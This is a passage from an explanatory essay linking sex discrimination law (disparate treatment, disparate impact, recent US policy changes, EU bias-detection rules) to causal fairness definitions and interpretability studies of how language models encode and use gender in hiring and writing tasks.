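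West Virginia and Idaho bar transgender girls and women from female school and college teams. B. P. J., a transgender girl in West Virginia, had taken puberty blockers and hormones, and her lawyers argued that the reasons for excluding most males did not apply to her. On 30 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld both states' laws in *West Virginia v. B. P. J.* (2026), decided together with *Little v. Hecox*. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for a six-justice majority. Both sides accepted that schools may exclude a boy who is no faster or stronger than the girls on the team. Kavanaugh reasoned that if general physical differences are enough to exclude him, states need not assess transgender athletes individually either. He considered such assessments almost impossible for a judge to make.

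This is close to the opposite of *Manhart*, where a general difference between the sexes could not justify the treatment of an individual. The Supreme Court explained that the settings differ, because Title VII generally requires employers to disregard sex, while the rules for school sport expressly allow separate teams. In a partial dissent quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Justice Sotomayor objected that states can now exclude such girls for a presumed advantage "even if the facts show that they do not" have one. Dorf on Law's *The BPJ Majority Adopts the Bostock Dissenters' Methodology* (2026) criticises the majority for confining its discussion of precedents that support individual challenges to an inadequate footnote.

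For a language model, the ruling means that a decision based on the same sentence about average strength can be lawful in one setting and unlawful in another. Stanford Law School's *AI Fairness Through Difference Awareness* uses the term "difference awareness" for a model's ability to treat groups differently.

### Neutral rules and proxies

Every case so far except *Feeney* involves disparate treatment, in which an employer treats people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact arises when a rule that doesn't mention sex or race excludes one group much more often than another, whatever the employer intended.

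The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact under Title VII in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma or a pass in an intelligence test, which excluded many black applicants and had no significant relation to job performance. *Dothard* applied the idea to sex. Alabama required prison guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds, which ruled out about 41% of American women and under 1% of men. The state argued that size indicated strength. The Court replied that the state could test strength directly, and struck down the requirements.

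Four federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for such cases in 1978, in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. If one group's pass rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's, they generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. For Alabama's size rule:

pass rate of women / pass rate of men ≈ 0.59 / 0.99 ≈ 0.6

A disparity alone doesn't make a rule unlawful. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the three steps that Congress wrote into the statute in 1991. The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then show that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.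 A requirement to lift 100 pounds, an example from the law firm Parsons Behle & Latimer, may exclude many more women than men but is lawful if the job requires it.

Height in *Dothard* was a proxy, a property that stands in for a protected attribute because the two are correlated. Correlation alone doesn't make using a property disparate treatment. In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), a company fired a 62-year-old man shortly before he had worked there long enough to earn his pension rights. Older workers tend to have served longer, but the Supreme Court ruled that age and length of service are distinct, so a decision based on service is not automatically one based on age. The company would have discriminated by age if it had targeted people with long service because it assumed they were old. Under this test, using the same property can be lawful or unlawful, depending on the employer's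 reason.

The European Commission drew a similar distinction in its guidelines on the *Test-Achats* ruling. A car insurer may charge more for a powerful engine, even if more men drive such cars, because engine size affects risk in its own right. It may not charge by the driver's height or weight, which would mostly reveal the driver's sex. Insurers could no longer use sex directly, but they still had an incentive to estimate it from properties that fell between these two cases. The economist Stephen McDonald (2015) examined British car insurance quotes before and after the ruling took effect and found signs that insurers had begun to set young drivers' prices partly by whether mostly men or mostly women worked in their occupations.

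*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) deals with text that reveals both a protected attribute and something a decision-maker may consider. The Supreme Court barred universities from giving applicants an advantage for their race. But Chief Justice Roberts allowed them to consider an applicant's account of how race had affected her life, such as overcoming discrimination, provided they credit her for a quality it shows, such as courage or determination, rather than for her race. He also warned universities against using essays to bring back the practice the Court had barred. Justice Sotomayor dismissed the allowance as an attempt to "put lipstick on a pig". An outsider would find it hard to tell from a single admission whether the university had rewarded the applicant's courage or her race.

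### Federal policy on disparate impact since 2025

The US government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact rules. President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts", according to the U.S. Department of Education. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program reports that the order directed agencies to "deprioritize enforcement". On 15 September 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, told its investigators to close all pending disparate-impact charges, according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2025).

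The U.S. Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act on 10 December 2025, and the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) did the same on 11 June 2026. Title VI prohibits discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, so these changes don't affect claims about sex.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises other agencies on the law, concluded in a June 2026 opinion that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions based on race to avoid liability. The opinion treats disparate impact only as a way to uncover probable intentional discrimination. It would presume tests and background checks to be job-related and require employers to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose.

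The National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) describes the opinion as binding on all federal agencies, but the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that it "does not itself amend Title VII or bind courts". The federal personnel office, OPM, has since deleted references to the Uniform Guidelines from its regulations. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind the guidelines has gone to the White House for review. The 1991 statute remains in force, so a rejected applicant can still bring a disparate-impact case herself, but she can expect little help from the EEOC. EU law still prohibits the equivalent, which it calls indirect discrimination.

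### Using data about sex and race to find bias

Checking whether a hiring system treats women worse requires knowing which applicants are women. European law allows for this. The EU's AI Act of 2024 allowed providers of high-risk AI systems, which include hiring software, to process special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved this permission into a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

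A developer may use such data only if other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough. It must limit who can see the data, keep them from other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Data protection law counts racial or ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation among the special categories, but not sex. A developer testing for racial bias therefore needs this permission, while one testing for differences between men and women can usually rely on the ordinary rules for personal data.

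American policy is moving the other way. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have had to report each year how many employees of each sex and race they have in ten broad job categories. In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the requirement (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The commission argued that it doesn't need the data to enforce the law, and that collecting them may encourage discrimination. The European rule rests on the assumption that an organisation can hold sensitive data for one purpose without using them for others, and the American proposal reflects doubt about that.

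### Can people set aside what they know?

Courts depend on the same assumption in jury trials. Suppose a man accused of stealing a car testifies that he is innocent, and the prosecution reveals an earlier conviction. The jurors may use the conviction to decide whether to believe his testimony, but not to conclude that he is the kind of person who steals cars. If a party asks, Rule 105 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the judge to tell them this, in what is called a limiting instruction. The instruction closely resembles the demand on a hiring model, which may use the technician's gender to choose a pronoun but not to set her score.

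Judges generally presume that jurors follow instructions, although judges have long had doubts about this. Justice Jackson wrote in 1949 that practising lawyers knew the presumption to be "unmitigated fiction". In *Bruton v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court made an exception for joint trials in which one defendant has confessed and named the other. It held that telling jurors to ignore the confession when judging the other defendant does not adequately protect that defendant.

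Nancy Steblay and colleagues (2006) combined 48 studies, with 8,474 participants in total, in which mock jurors learned of evidence that a judge then told them to disregard. The evidence still shifted their verdicts toward the side it favored, and the instruction did not reliably remove this effect. Jurors followed the instruction better when the judge explained why the evidence was inadmissible.

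How well people disregard information seems to depend on the reason they are given for disregarding it. Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers (1997) gave mock jurors a murder case with an incriminating recording. Jurors largely ignored the recording when the judge excluded it because it was hard to make out, but it still influenced them when he excluded it because the police had obtained it illegally. They were more willing to discard evidence they thought unreliable than evidence they thought true. If this carries over to employers, they should find it harder to set aside a true average, like the one in *Manhart*, than a false belief about women.

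These studies mostly concern evidence that jurors should ignore completely, but Roselle Wissler and Michael Saks (1985) tested limiting instructions like the one about the car thief. About three quarters of their mock jurors convicted when the defendant had an earlier conviction for the same crime, compared with fewer than half when he had none. The earlier conviction made no difference to how truthful they thought he was, so they apparently used it in the forbidden way and not in the permitted one. It is uncertain how large the effect is in real trials, because mock jurors have no real defendant in front of them and many of these experiments leave out group deliberation.

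In *On the Epistemic Costs of Implicit Bias*, the philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler (2011) argues that knowing a stereotype has drawbacks even for people who reject it. She begins with the black historian John Hope Franklin, who in 1995 was hosting a dinner at his Washington club when a white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the black people at the club were staff, so the woman's guess had some statistical support. According to Gendler, anyone who lives in a society organised by race must either miss facts about how groups differ, and so know less about the world, or learn them and spend effort controlling the associations that come with them.

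Her evidence for that effort includes an experiment in which white participants with stronger implicit bias did worse on a concentration task after talking with a black person. The experiment relied on the theory that self-control draws on a limited supply of mental energy, but a 2016 attempt to replicate the theory's basic effect in 23 laboratories found almost no effect. The philosopher Joshua Mugg also replied that regularly practising control over one's responses might be beneficial. Her dilemma doesn't depend on that experiment, though, since the associations can distort judgement whether or not controlling them is tiring.

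Organisations can rely less on willpower by keeping information about protected traits from the people who make decisions. The EEOC has long suggested that employers who need data on applicants' race collect it on a tear-off sheet and keep the sheet away from whoever makes the selection. But the technician's interviewer will still see her, and a language model that reads her whole CV will read any cues to her sex along with her qualifications.

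### What a model builder can take from the law

These rulings are useful to model builders because they test the relation between an attribute, a decision and a justification. The attribute can be present, accurate and even prominent without any breach. Courts first ask whether the decision would change if the person's sex were different. If it would, the employer needs a justification that the law recognises for that kind of decision, which in employment means a requirement of the job itself rather than an average for men or women. If the decision depends on some other property, courts ask whether that property bears on the job or merely indicates sex.

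A developer can run the model again with the other name, as Gao and colleagues did, and compare the answers, whereas a court can only imagine what an employer would have done with a different applicant. This causal comparison needs to be defined more precisely than courts have defined it, and the dispute in *Bostock* over what to hold constant applies directly. For example, changing "she" to "he" on a CV that lists a women's football team makes a different comparison from changing both the pronoun and the team.

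A test based on purpose is harder to apply to a language model, because *Feeney* and *Hazen Paper* depend on why someone chose a rule, and a model's developer may never have chosen the pattern that lowers the technician's score. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about software that screens job applicants, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that the plaintiff had not adequately alleged intentional discrimination, but let his disparate-impact claims proceed. Such claims would become much harder to win if courts adopted the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, under which disparate impact matters only as evidence of intent.

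The law also restricts some ways of correcting bias. When New Haven threw out a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it, the Supreme Court ruled in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) that the city had discriminated by race. The 1991 act forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests by race or sex. A developer who added four points to every woman's score to cancel a measured bias could therefore violate the same rules as the bias itself. Preventing gender from affecting the score in the first place would fit the doctrine better. But Congress and the courts wrote these rules for people and paper tests, and the rules don't specify which changes inside a model would count as preventing this.

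## How can the difference be stated precisely enough to test in a model?

The but-for test in *Bostock* changes a person's sex and checks whether the decision changes, but people disagree about what else should change along with the person's sex. The technician's sex may have influenced which course she took, which jobs she applied for and which football team appears on her CV. A causal graph lists these influences separately, so researchers can examine each one.

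### Admissions at Berkeley

In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley accepted about 44% of the men who applied to its graduate programmes and 35% of the women. Peter Bickel and two colleagues broke the figures down by department in a 1975 paper in *Science* and found little sign that admissions committees favoured men. The six largest departments account for much of the puzzle:

| Department | Women accepted | Men accepted | Women applying | Men applying |
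|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 62% | 108 | 825 |
| B | 68% | 63% | 25 | 560 |
| C | 34% | 37% | 593 | 325 |
| D | 35% | 33% | 375 | 417 |
| E | 24% | 28% | 393 | 191 |
| F | 7% | 6% | 341 | 373 |

About half of the men applied to departments A and B, which accepted almost two thirds of their applicants, but only 7% of the women did. Across the six departments, 44.5% of men and 30.3% of women were admitted. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, recalculated these rates as if both sexes had applied to the departments in the same proportions, and got 39% for men and 43% for women.

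The causal graph for this example has three variables and three arrows:

sex → department → admission

sex → admission

An arrow means that one variable directly influences another. Each variable also has an equation that lists what it depends on:

department = f(sex, other causes)

admission = g(sex, department, other causes)

An *intervention* replaces one of these equations with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. For example, do(department = A) makes everyone apply to department A, whatever they would have chosen.

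Intervening on a variable can give a very different answer from comparing groups in the data. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) gives a hypothetical example of an employer who prefers men and also prefers people without a criminal record. Nearly all the men in the example have a record, and hardly any of the women do. The two preferences almost cancel out, so the employer hires 6% of people with a record and 5% of people without one. If criminal records were assigned at random, the employer would hire 3.5% of people with a record and 12.5% of people without one.

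### Direct and indirect effects

Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, quotes an American appeals court as saying that the central question in a discrimination case is whether the employer would have done the same if the employee's sex had been different "and everything else had been the same". Pearl takes this to describe the *direct effect* of sex, the part that doesn't pass through any other variable in the causal graph. An *indirect effect* passes through another variable, such as qualifications or the choice of department.

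Let D(s) be the department an applicant would choose if their sex were s, and A(s, d) the decision on an applicant of sex s to department d. With E for the average over applicants, Pearl's definitions become:

direct effect = E[A(female, D(male))] − E[A(male, D(male))]

indirect effect = E[A(male, D(female))] − E[A(male, D(male))]

The direct effect is how much the men's admission rate would change if they applied to the same departments as before but the committees treated them as women. The indirect effect is how much it would change if the men applied where women would and the committees still treated them as men.

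If nothing else influences both the choice of department and the decision, we can calculate both effects from the table. Women's acceptance rates combined with men's choice of departments give 51.5%, so the direct effect is +7.0 points. Men's rates combined with women's choices give 30.3%, so the indirect effect is −14.2 points. The total difference between women and men is also −14.2 points, so the two effects don't add up to the total. Women's largest advantage was in department A, where few of them applied. If we use women's choice of departments instead, the direct effect is almost zero. Pearl shows that the effects always add up when the equations are linear, but not in general.

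Comparing men and women within a department isolates the direct effect of sex only if nothing else influences both the choice of department and the admission decision. This condition may not hold. Bickel and the statistician William Kruskal debated whether an applicant's state of residence might affect both.

In a larger graph, a cause can affect an outcome along many paths. Weinberger's *Path-Specific Effects* discusses birth-control pills, which raise the risk of blood clots through a chemical in the blood and lower it by preventing pregnancy. A *path-specific effect* is how much the outcome would change if a change in the cause were passed along only one chosen path.

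*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) describes a method, very close to activation patching, for calculating such an effect in two passes. The first pass sets the attribute to one value, such as male, and computes every variable in the graph. The second pass sets the attribute to the other value and recomputes every variable, using new inputs along the chosen paths and stored values from the first pass for the rest.

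A human applicant can't apply once as a man and once as a woman with the same history. Pearl points out that measuring such effects in medicine would mean testing the same patients with and without the treatment. But a researcher can run a language model on the same CV repeatedly and replace any internal value with one copied from an earlier run. Researchers can therefore measure effects inside a model that they could only estimate at Berkeley by making assumptions.

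### Which paths are fair?

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, propose two labels for variables that sex influences. A variable is *resolving* if people accept its dependence on sex as non-discriminatory, as many do with the choice of department at Berkeley. A *proxy* is a variable that should not affect the decision, such as a first name. On a sceptical view, every path from sex to the decision is suspect unless it passes through a resolving variable, while on a benevolent view only paths through a proxy are unacceptable.

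A decision R is free of proxy discrimination if its probabilities stay the same whatever value p or p′ an intervention gives the proxy P:

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

Gao and colleagues' hiring experiment approximates this test, with the name as the proxy.

Keeping gender out of a decision can require information about gender, so hiding the proxy from the decision-maker isn't always enough. Suppose a program rates leadership from CVs and wrongly takes 2 points off anyone who lists a women's football team. An employer who sees only the rating will pass the penalty on without knowing about the team. To undo the penalty, the employer has to know who listed the team and add the 2 points back. Kilbertus and colleagues likewise find that a predictor without access to sex generally can't remove the unfair influence of sex without also losing influence that passes through resolving variables.

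Nabi and Shpitser judge whole paths instead of single variables. They define discrimination as an effect of sex along paths that people have deemed unfair, and they fit a predictor to the data under the constraint that this effect stays close to zero. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, object that this method averages over every variable downstream of an unfair influence, which discards what those variables reveal about the individual. They propose correcting the variables instead. For example, if a biased referee takes 3 points off every woman's rating, the correction raises one woman's 6 to a 9 and another's 4 to a 7, which removes the penalty but keeps the difference between them.

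It works only if the 3-point estimate is right, and on an employment test it could violate the 1991 ban on adjusting scores by sex.

None of these methods determines which paths are fair. Nabi and Shpitser note that a fitness test may be appropriate for construction workers but not for accountants, although the graph is the same for both jobs. The graphs for Berkeley and *Griggs* are also similar, with department choice in the middle of one and a high-school diploma in the middle of the other. Many people accept the path through department choice, but the Supreme Court ruled against the employer over the diploma requirement. Even the Berkeley path would be judged unfair if a department had put women off applying by treating its female students badly. In his thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), Kilbertus describes the labels as deliberate judgement calls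 that depend on context.

More data wouldn't settle the matter either, because statistics alone can't always show which causal model produced them. Kilbertus and colleagues construct two causal models that produce identical statistics for sex, qualifications, outcomes and the best possible prediction. In one, sex affects the prediction only through a resolving variable, while in the other, sex also affects it by other routes.

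### A toy model with two problems

The technician's case combines two problems that need different fixes. In the *use problem*, the same information about her gender affects both the pronoun and the hiring score, when it should affect only the pronoun. In the *evidence problem*, the model chooses the pronoun based on both the word "her" and the stereotype about technicians, but it should rely only on the word.

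Three equations are enough to show both:

x = c + 0.6s

P(he) = sigmoid(2x)

hiring score = skill + 0.5x

Here c is the gender stated in the text and s is the stereotype for the occupation. Each is −1 for female and +1 for male, and c is 0 if the text doesn't state a gender. The sum x stands for the model's gender direction. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability. The model's only possible outputs are "he" and "she". The numbers 0.6, 2 and 0.5 are arbitrary.

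For a technician, s is +1. If the text calls her "she", x is −1 + 0.6 = −0.4, and the probability of "he" is 0.31. The stereotype has weakened the effect of the stated gender but not reversed it. If the text states no gender, x is 0.6 and the probability of "he" is 0.77. The hiring score also has a problem, since a technician called "she" loses 0.2 points and an equally skilled one called "he" gains 0.8.

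The table shows what different repairs do. The last column is the difference in score between a man and a woman with the same skill.

| Repair | P(he) if the text says "she" | P(he) if gender is unstated | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 0.77 | 1.0 |
| Set x to zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Cut the link from x to the score | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0 |
| Remove 0.6s from x | 0.12 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Cut the link and remove 0.6s | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0 |

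Setting x to zero makes the score fair, but it also removes the information that the technician is a woman. Cutting the link to the score solves the use problem but leaves the evidence problem. Removing the stereotype solves the evidence problem, so a developer who checked only the pronouns would count it as a success. However, the use problem remains, and the woman now loses 0.5 points instead of 0.2, because the stereotype of the male technician had been offsetting part of the effect of her gender on the score.

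Pearl makes a similar distinction about a drug that causes headaches. Patients also get headaches for other reasons, so preventing the headaches the drug causes is different from preventing every headache. Likewise, x can differ from zero because of the stereotype or because of a stated fact, and setting it to zero removes the influence of both.

People in the eye-tracking study relied on the stereotype until the text stated the character's gender, a pattern that no row of the table shows. A model that used s only when c was zero would give "he" a probability of 0.12 for the technician called "she" and 0.77 for the one whose gender is unstated. Whether 0.77 is acceptable depends on the task. A reader may need to guess to follow an ambiguous sentence, but a program that writes references for strangers can use "they".

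### The same test for features

A real model has no labelled c and s, so researchers have to look for features that play these parts. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, define what such a feature f should do on a task T, using the probability p of the model's answer y:

IE(T, f) = log p(y | f) − log p(y | do(f = 0))

IE, the feature's indirect effect, is how much less likely the answer becomes when a researcher ablates the feature. It is called indirect because the feature lies between the prompt and the answer. Shan and Mueller require IE to be zero on tasks where the feature is causally irrelevant and nonzero where it is relevant. They count gender as relevant to classifying first names and irrelevant to occupations, and they test this requirement by ablating sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google.

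In the toy example where the technician is called "she", the answer is "she". Ablating c lowers the answer's probability from 0.69 to 0.23, an indirect effect of about 1.1. Ablating s raises it to 0.88, an effect of about −0.24. Both effects are nonzero, so we can't tell which feature is legitimate from the size of an effect alone. Someone has to decide that the stereotype is irrelevant to this sentence before its effect can be counted as a fault.

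The definition fits the evidence problem well if the model represents the stereotype in separate features, because a researcher can then ablate those and leave the rest. It helps less with the use problem, where the feature x should affect the pronoun but not the score. Ablating x everywhere removes both effects, so a researcher would have to block only the path from x to the score instead of ablating the feature itself.

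### Is sex a separable cause?

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) objects to drawing sex as a separate cause in a causal graph. Such graphs assume *modularity*, which means that one mechanism can change while the others stay the same. In the Berkeley graph, the departments women apply to could change, and sex would still be the same thing with the same direct effect on admission. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny this, because they think such patterns are part of what sex is as a social status.

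Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare being a man or a woman with being Catholic. Believing in the resurrection and going to Sunday Mass are part of what being Catholic consists in, rather than effects of some separate property. A modular graph would imply that all Catholics could switch to Saturday services at a synagogue without changing what "Catholic" means or its other effects. Similarly, they argue, the fact that more men than women apply to study mathematics is part of the social meaning of being a man or a woman.

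They also imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This would be irrational and unkind, but it would not be wrong in the way sex discrimination is, because earlobes have no wider social meaning. If people with attached earlobes were routinely steered away from mathematics, rejecting them would become a different kind of act. On this view, the "indirect" patterns that the graph separates from sex make the "direct" effect discriminatory.

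Pearl had already answered earlier critics of modularity by arguing that a model can define an intervention even if it is physically impossible. In a 2014 commentary, Clark and Madelyn Glymour defended treating race and sex as causes. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that an intervention can change what the object is. A water molecule that loses a hydrogen atom is no longer water, and what remains behaves differently.

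Kilbertus and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by intervening on proxies, such as the name on a CV, which doesn't require anyone to imagine the same woman having lived as a man. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that researchers usually misinterpret these experiments too, but they accept that one can change a single detail about a candidate and see how a decision-maker responds. If the decision changes with the name, the name affected it, whatever sex consists in. Their argument is stronger against inferring that a decision-maker treats women fairly because changing the name makes no difference. An employer who ignores names but marks down every CV that mentions a women's college would pass a name-swap test and still treat women worse.

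Inside a language model, the researcher changes numbers in a computation, not a person's place in society. Blocking one connection leaves the model's other weights unchanged, so the mechanisms are modular in the sense Pearl needs. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's doubt also applies to what the numbers represent. In the toy model, removing 0.6s leaves c unchanged because the equation keeps them separate. A trained model learned what "woman" means and which jobs women do from the same sentences, so it may not have stored them separately.

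## Can a model encode gender without acting on it?

In the toy model, x always affects the hiring score unless someone removes the link between them. A trained network may never have formed such a link. A probe could then detect an applicant's gender in the network's representations, even though changing the gender would not change the output. The first systematic evidence for this came from experiments on grammar, and later experiments tested gender directly.

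### Removing a property to see what changes

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues asked which grammatical properties Google's 2018 language model BERT uses to predict words. They trained a linear probe to read a property from BERT's final representations, then removed the direction the probe relied on. They repeated both steps on what was left until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Finally, they checked how often BERT still predicted the right word.

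Removing anything from a representation can do damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. If removing the property does no more harm than removing random directions, there is no evidence that BERT uses it. The table gives results for four of the six properties.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest answer | Words right before removal | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
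|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word class (noun, verb etc.) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

BERT's starting accuracy is high because its input included the words it had to predict. Probes identified phrase boundaries about 25 points more accurately than guessing would, but removing the boundary information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Across the six properties, the correlation between probe accuracy and importance to prediction was only 0.085, although six properties are too few to rule out a relationship.

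A probe can use any direction that separates the examples, but the rest of the network responds only to what its own weights pick out. For example, the choice between "he" and "she" depends on h · (u(he) − u(she)), so any part of h at right angles to u(he) − u(she) doesn't affect that choice, even if a probe can easily read gender from it. Attention heads and feed-forward units in earlier layers are likewise unaffected by any part of their input that their weights don't pick out.

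The removal method in this experiment was crude. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with a finer set of 45 word classes, and the method removed 765 directions from a space with only 768 dimensions. BERT's accuracy fell from 94% to 15%, but removing as many random directions lowered it even further, to 5%. A more precise method removed only 45 directions and left accuracy at 65%, compared with 94% for the random control. So BERT does use word class, but much of the original damage came from the removal method.

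Dobrzeniecka and colleagues lacked the data to retest the phrase-boundary result. The problem is less likely to have distorted that result, since a method that removes too much should exaggerate a property's importance, and the original test showed none. However, BERT may have finished using phrase boundaries in an earlier layer. Later layers can also restore what a researcher removes. When Elazar and colleagues removed word class from one of the first seven layers, the accuracy of probes on the layers after it fell by only 6 to 13 points.

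### A name that has no effect and a style that does

The same question arises for gender when someone asks a chatbot to draft a letter. *It's How You Ask* describes an experiment with 427 real requests for help with an email, a job application or a resignation letter. GPT-4 rewrote each request in two versions, one of which had features that linguists find more often in women's language, such as hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives ("lovely") and "we" instead of "I". The other was more direct and used features associated with men. GPT-4, Gemma 2, Mistral and a small Llama model then answered both versions.

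Requests written in the style associated with women tended to get replies with shorter words and easier sentences. The effect was clearest for emails and job applications.

The researchers then added an instruction to sign off with a particular name, chosen from the most common women's and men's names in the 1990 US census. They compared the replies on six measures, such as length and reading difficulty, for each of the three kinds of document. Writing style made a statistically significant difference in seven of these 18 comparisons, and the gender of the name in none. The table shows the average US school grade needed to read the job applications:

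| | Woman's name | Man's name |
|---|---|---|
| Style associated with women | 13.4 | 13.2 |
| Style associated with men | 13.7 | 13.7 |

The effect of style is consistent but small, at a little under half a school year.

At the fifth of the Llama model's 28 layers, probes identified the gender of the name with an accuracy of 0.717 (guessing would give 0.5) and the writing style with an accuracy of 0.988. The lower figure may understate how strongly the model represents the name, because the researchers averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a request. Style affects many of those tokens, while the name takes up only one or two.

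They also used activation patching, replacing the representations of a request in one style with those of its counterpart. Patching the first eight layers changed the model's predictions most. But the two requests differ in most of their words, so the swap transfers much more than gendered style. The researchers did not try patching for names.

So a model can encode gender without using it for a particular output. The evidence for this is weakened by the use of two models, since the replies in the name experiment apparently came from GPT-4, while the probes ran on Llama. GPT-4 surely encodes that Mary is usually a woman's name, so the conclusion probably holds for it as well. But when requests were in the style associated with women, resignation letters signed with a woman's name averaged 243 words, and those signed with a man's name averaged 275. With only 27 requests, that gap could be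 chance or a real effect.

Even without that route, the models weren't neutral. Their replies changed when the writing style changed, and Kilbertus and colleagues would call writing style a proxy for gender. A developer who had tested only names would have found no problem.

It is less clear that the models were responding to gender, since they might answer hesitant requests more plainly without connecting them to women. The researchers tested whether the models were imitating the request, and found that its complexity explained at most 34% of the variation in the complexity of the replies. Human raters found the rewrites in the style associated with women less realistic (3.35 out of 5, compared with 4.33), so some of the effect may be a response to odd prompts. Still, a woman who writes this way gets the plainer letter whatever the mechanism.

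The result also does not mean that models ignore names in general. In the hiring experiment by Gao and colleagues, changing the name shifted the decisions of eleven of thirteen models.

### Why the direction that reads a concept may not change it

Even when a model uses gender, the direction that best detects it may be the wrong one to intervene on. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) show mathematically in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that a concept can have two different representations.

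One is for reading. The difference between the word vectors, u(queen) − u(king), points along a reading direction r. The dot product of r with the model's final vector h indicates how strongly the model favours "queen" over "king". The other representation is for writing, meaning that a researcher can add it to h to change the output. It comes from pairs of contexts such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England", which differ in gender and nothing else. A writing direction w for gender has to satisfy two conditions:

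w · r(gender) > 0

w · r(other) = 0, for every other concept that can vary independently of gender

The output language, English or French, is one such concept. Suppose vectors have two numbers, r(gender) is (1, 1) and r(French) is (0, 1). Then w is (1, 0). Adding w to h raises the gender score by 1 and doesn't change the French score. Adding the reading direction (1, 1) instead raises the gender score by 2 and the French score by 1, so the model becomes more likely to write in French.

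The two directions would be the same if the reading directions of independent concepts were always at right angles. Training doesn't guarantee this, because the whole space can be stretched in ways that change the angles but not the model's predictions. Park and colleagues define a different way of measuring angles under which the two directions are the same.

A trained probe also picks up whatever correlates with the concept. In an example from Park and colleagues, French text is mostly about men, so a probe for gender would partly learn to detect French.

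Noise can also make the two directions differ. Suppose that texts about women and texts about men differ on average by 2 on one coordinate, where the variance within each group is 4, and by 1 on another, where the variance is 0.25. If the coordinates vary independently, the best linear probe divides each difference by its variance, which gives weights of 0.5 and 4. The probe therefore relies mostly on the second coordinate, and pushing along its direction would barely change the first, where the groups differ more.

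Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, from one adjusted for variance to the plain difference between the two groups' averages. They set the strength of each push so that all disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. For truthfulness, pushing along the best probe's direction had 21–64% of the effect of pushing along the difference in averages. For positive and negative sentiment, the two worked about equally well. The size of the gap therefore depends on the concept, and they did not test gender.

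*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for individual medical questions. Steering means adding a direction to the model's representations to change its output. The probe's confidence did not correlate (r = −0.002) with the effect of steering.

If removing a probe's gender direction leaves a hiring score unchanged, the score may still depend on gender information that lies along a different direction.

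### Input features and output features

Sparse autoencoder features show a similar division. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which respond to particular words in the text, from output features, which make the model produce particular words. For each feature, they list the 20 words whose vectors best match the feature's vector. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating words that appear on this list. For the output score, they boost the feature while the model processes a neutral phrase, "In my experience," and measure how likely the model becomes to continue with a word from the list.

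They scored 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, they tended to have high output scores and input scores near zero. Features in the layers between mostly scored low on both, and few features in any layer scored high on both.

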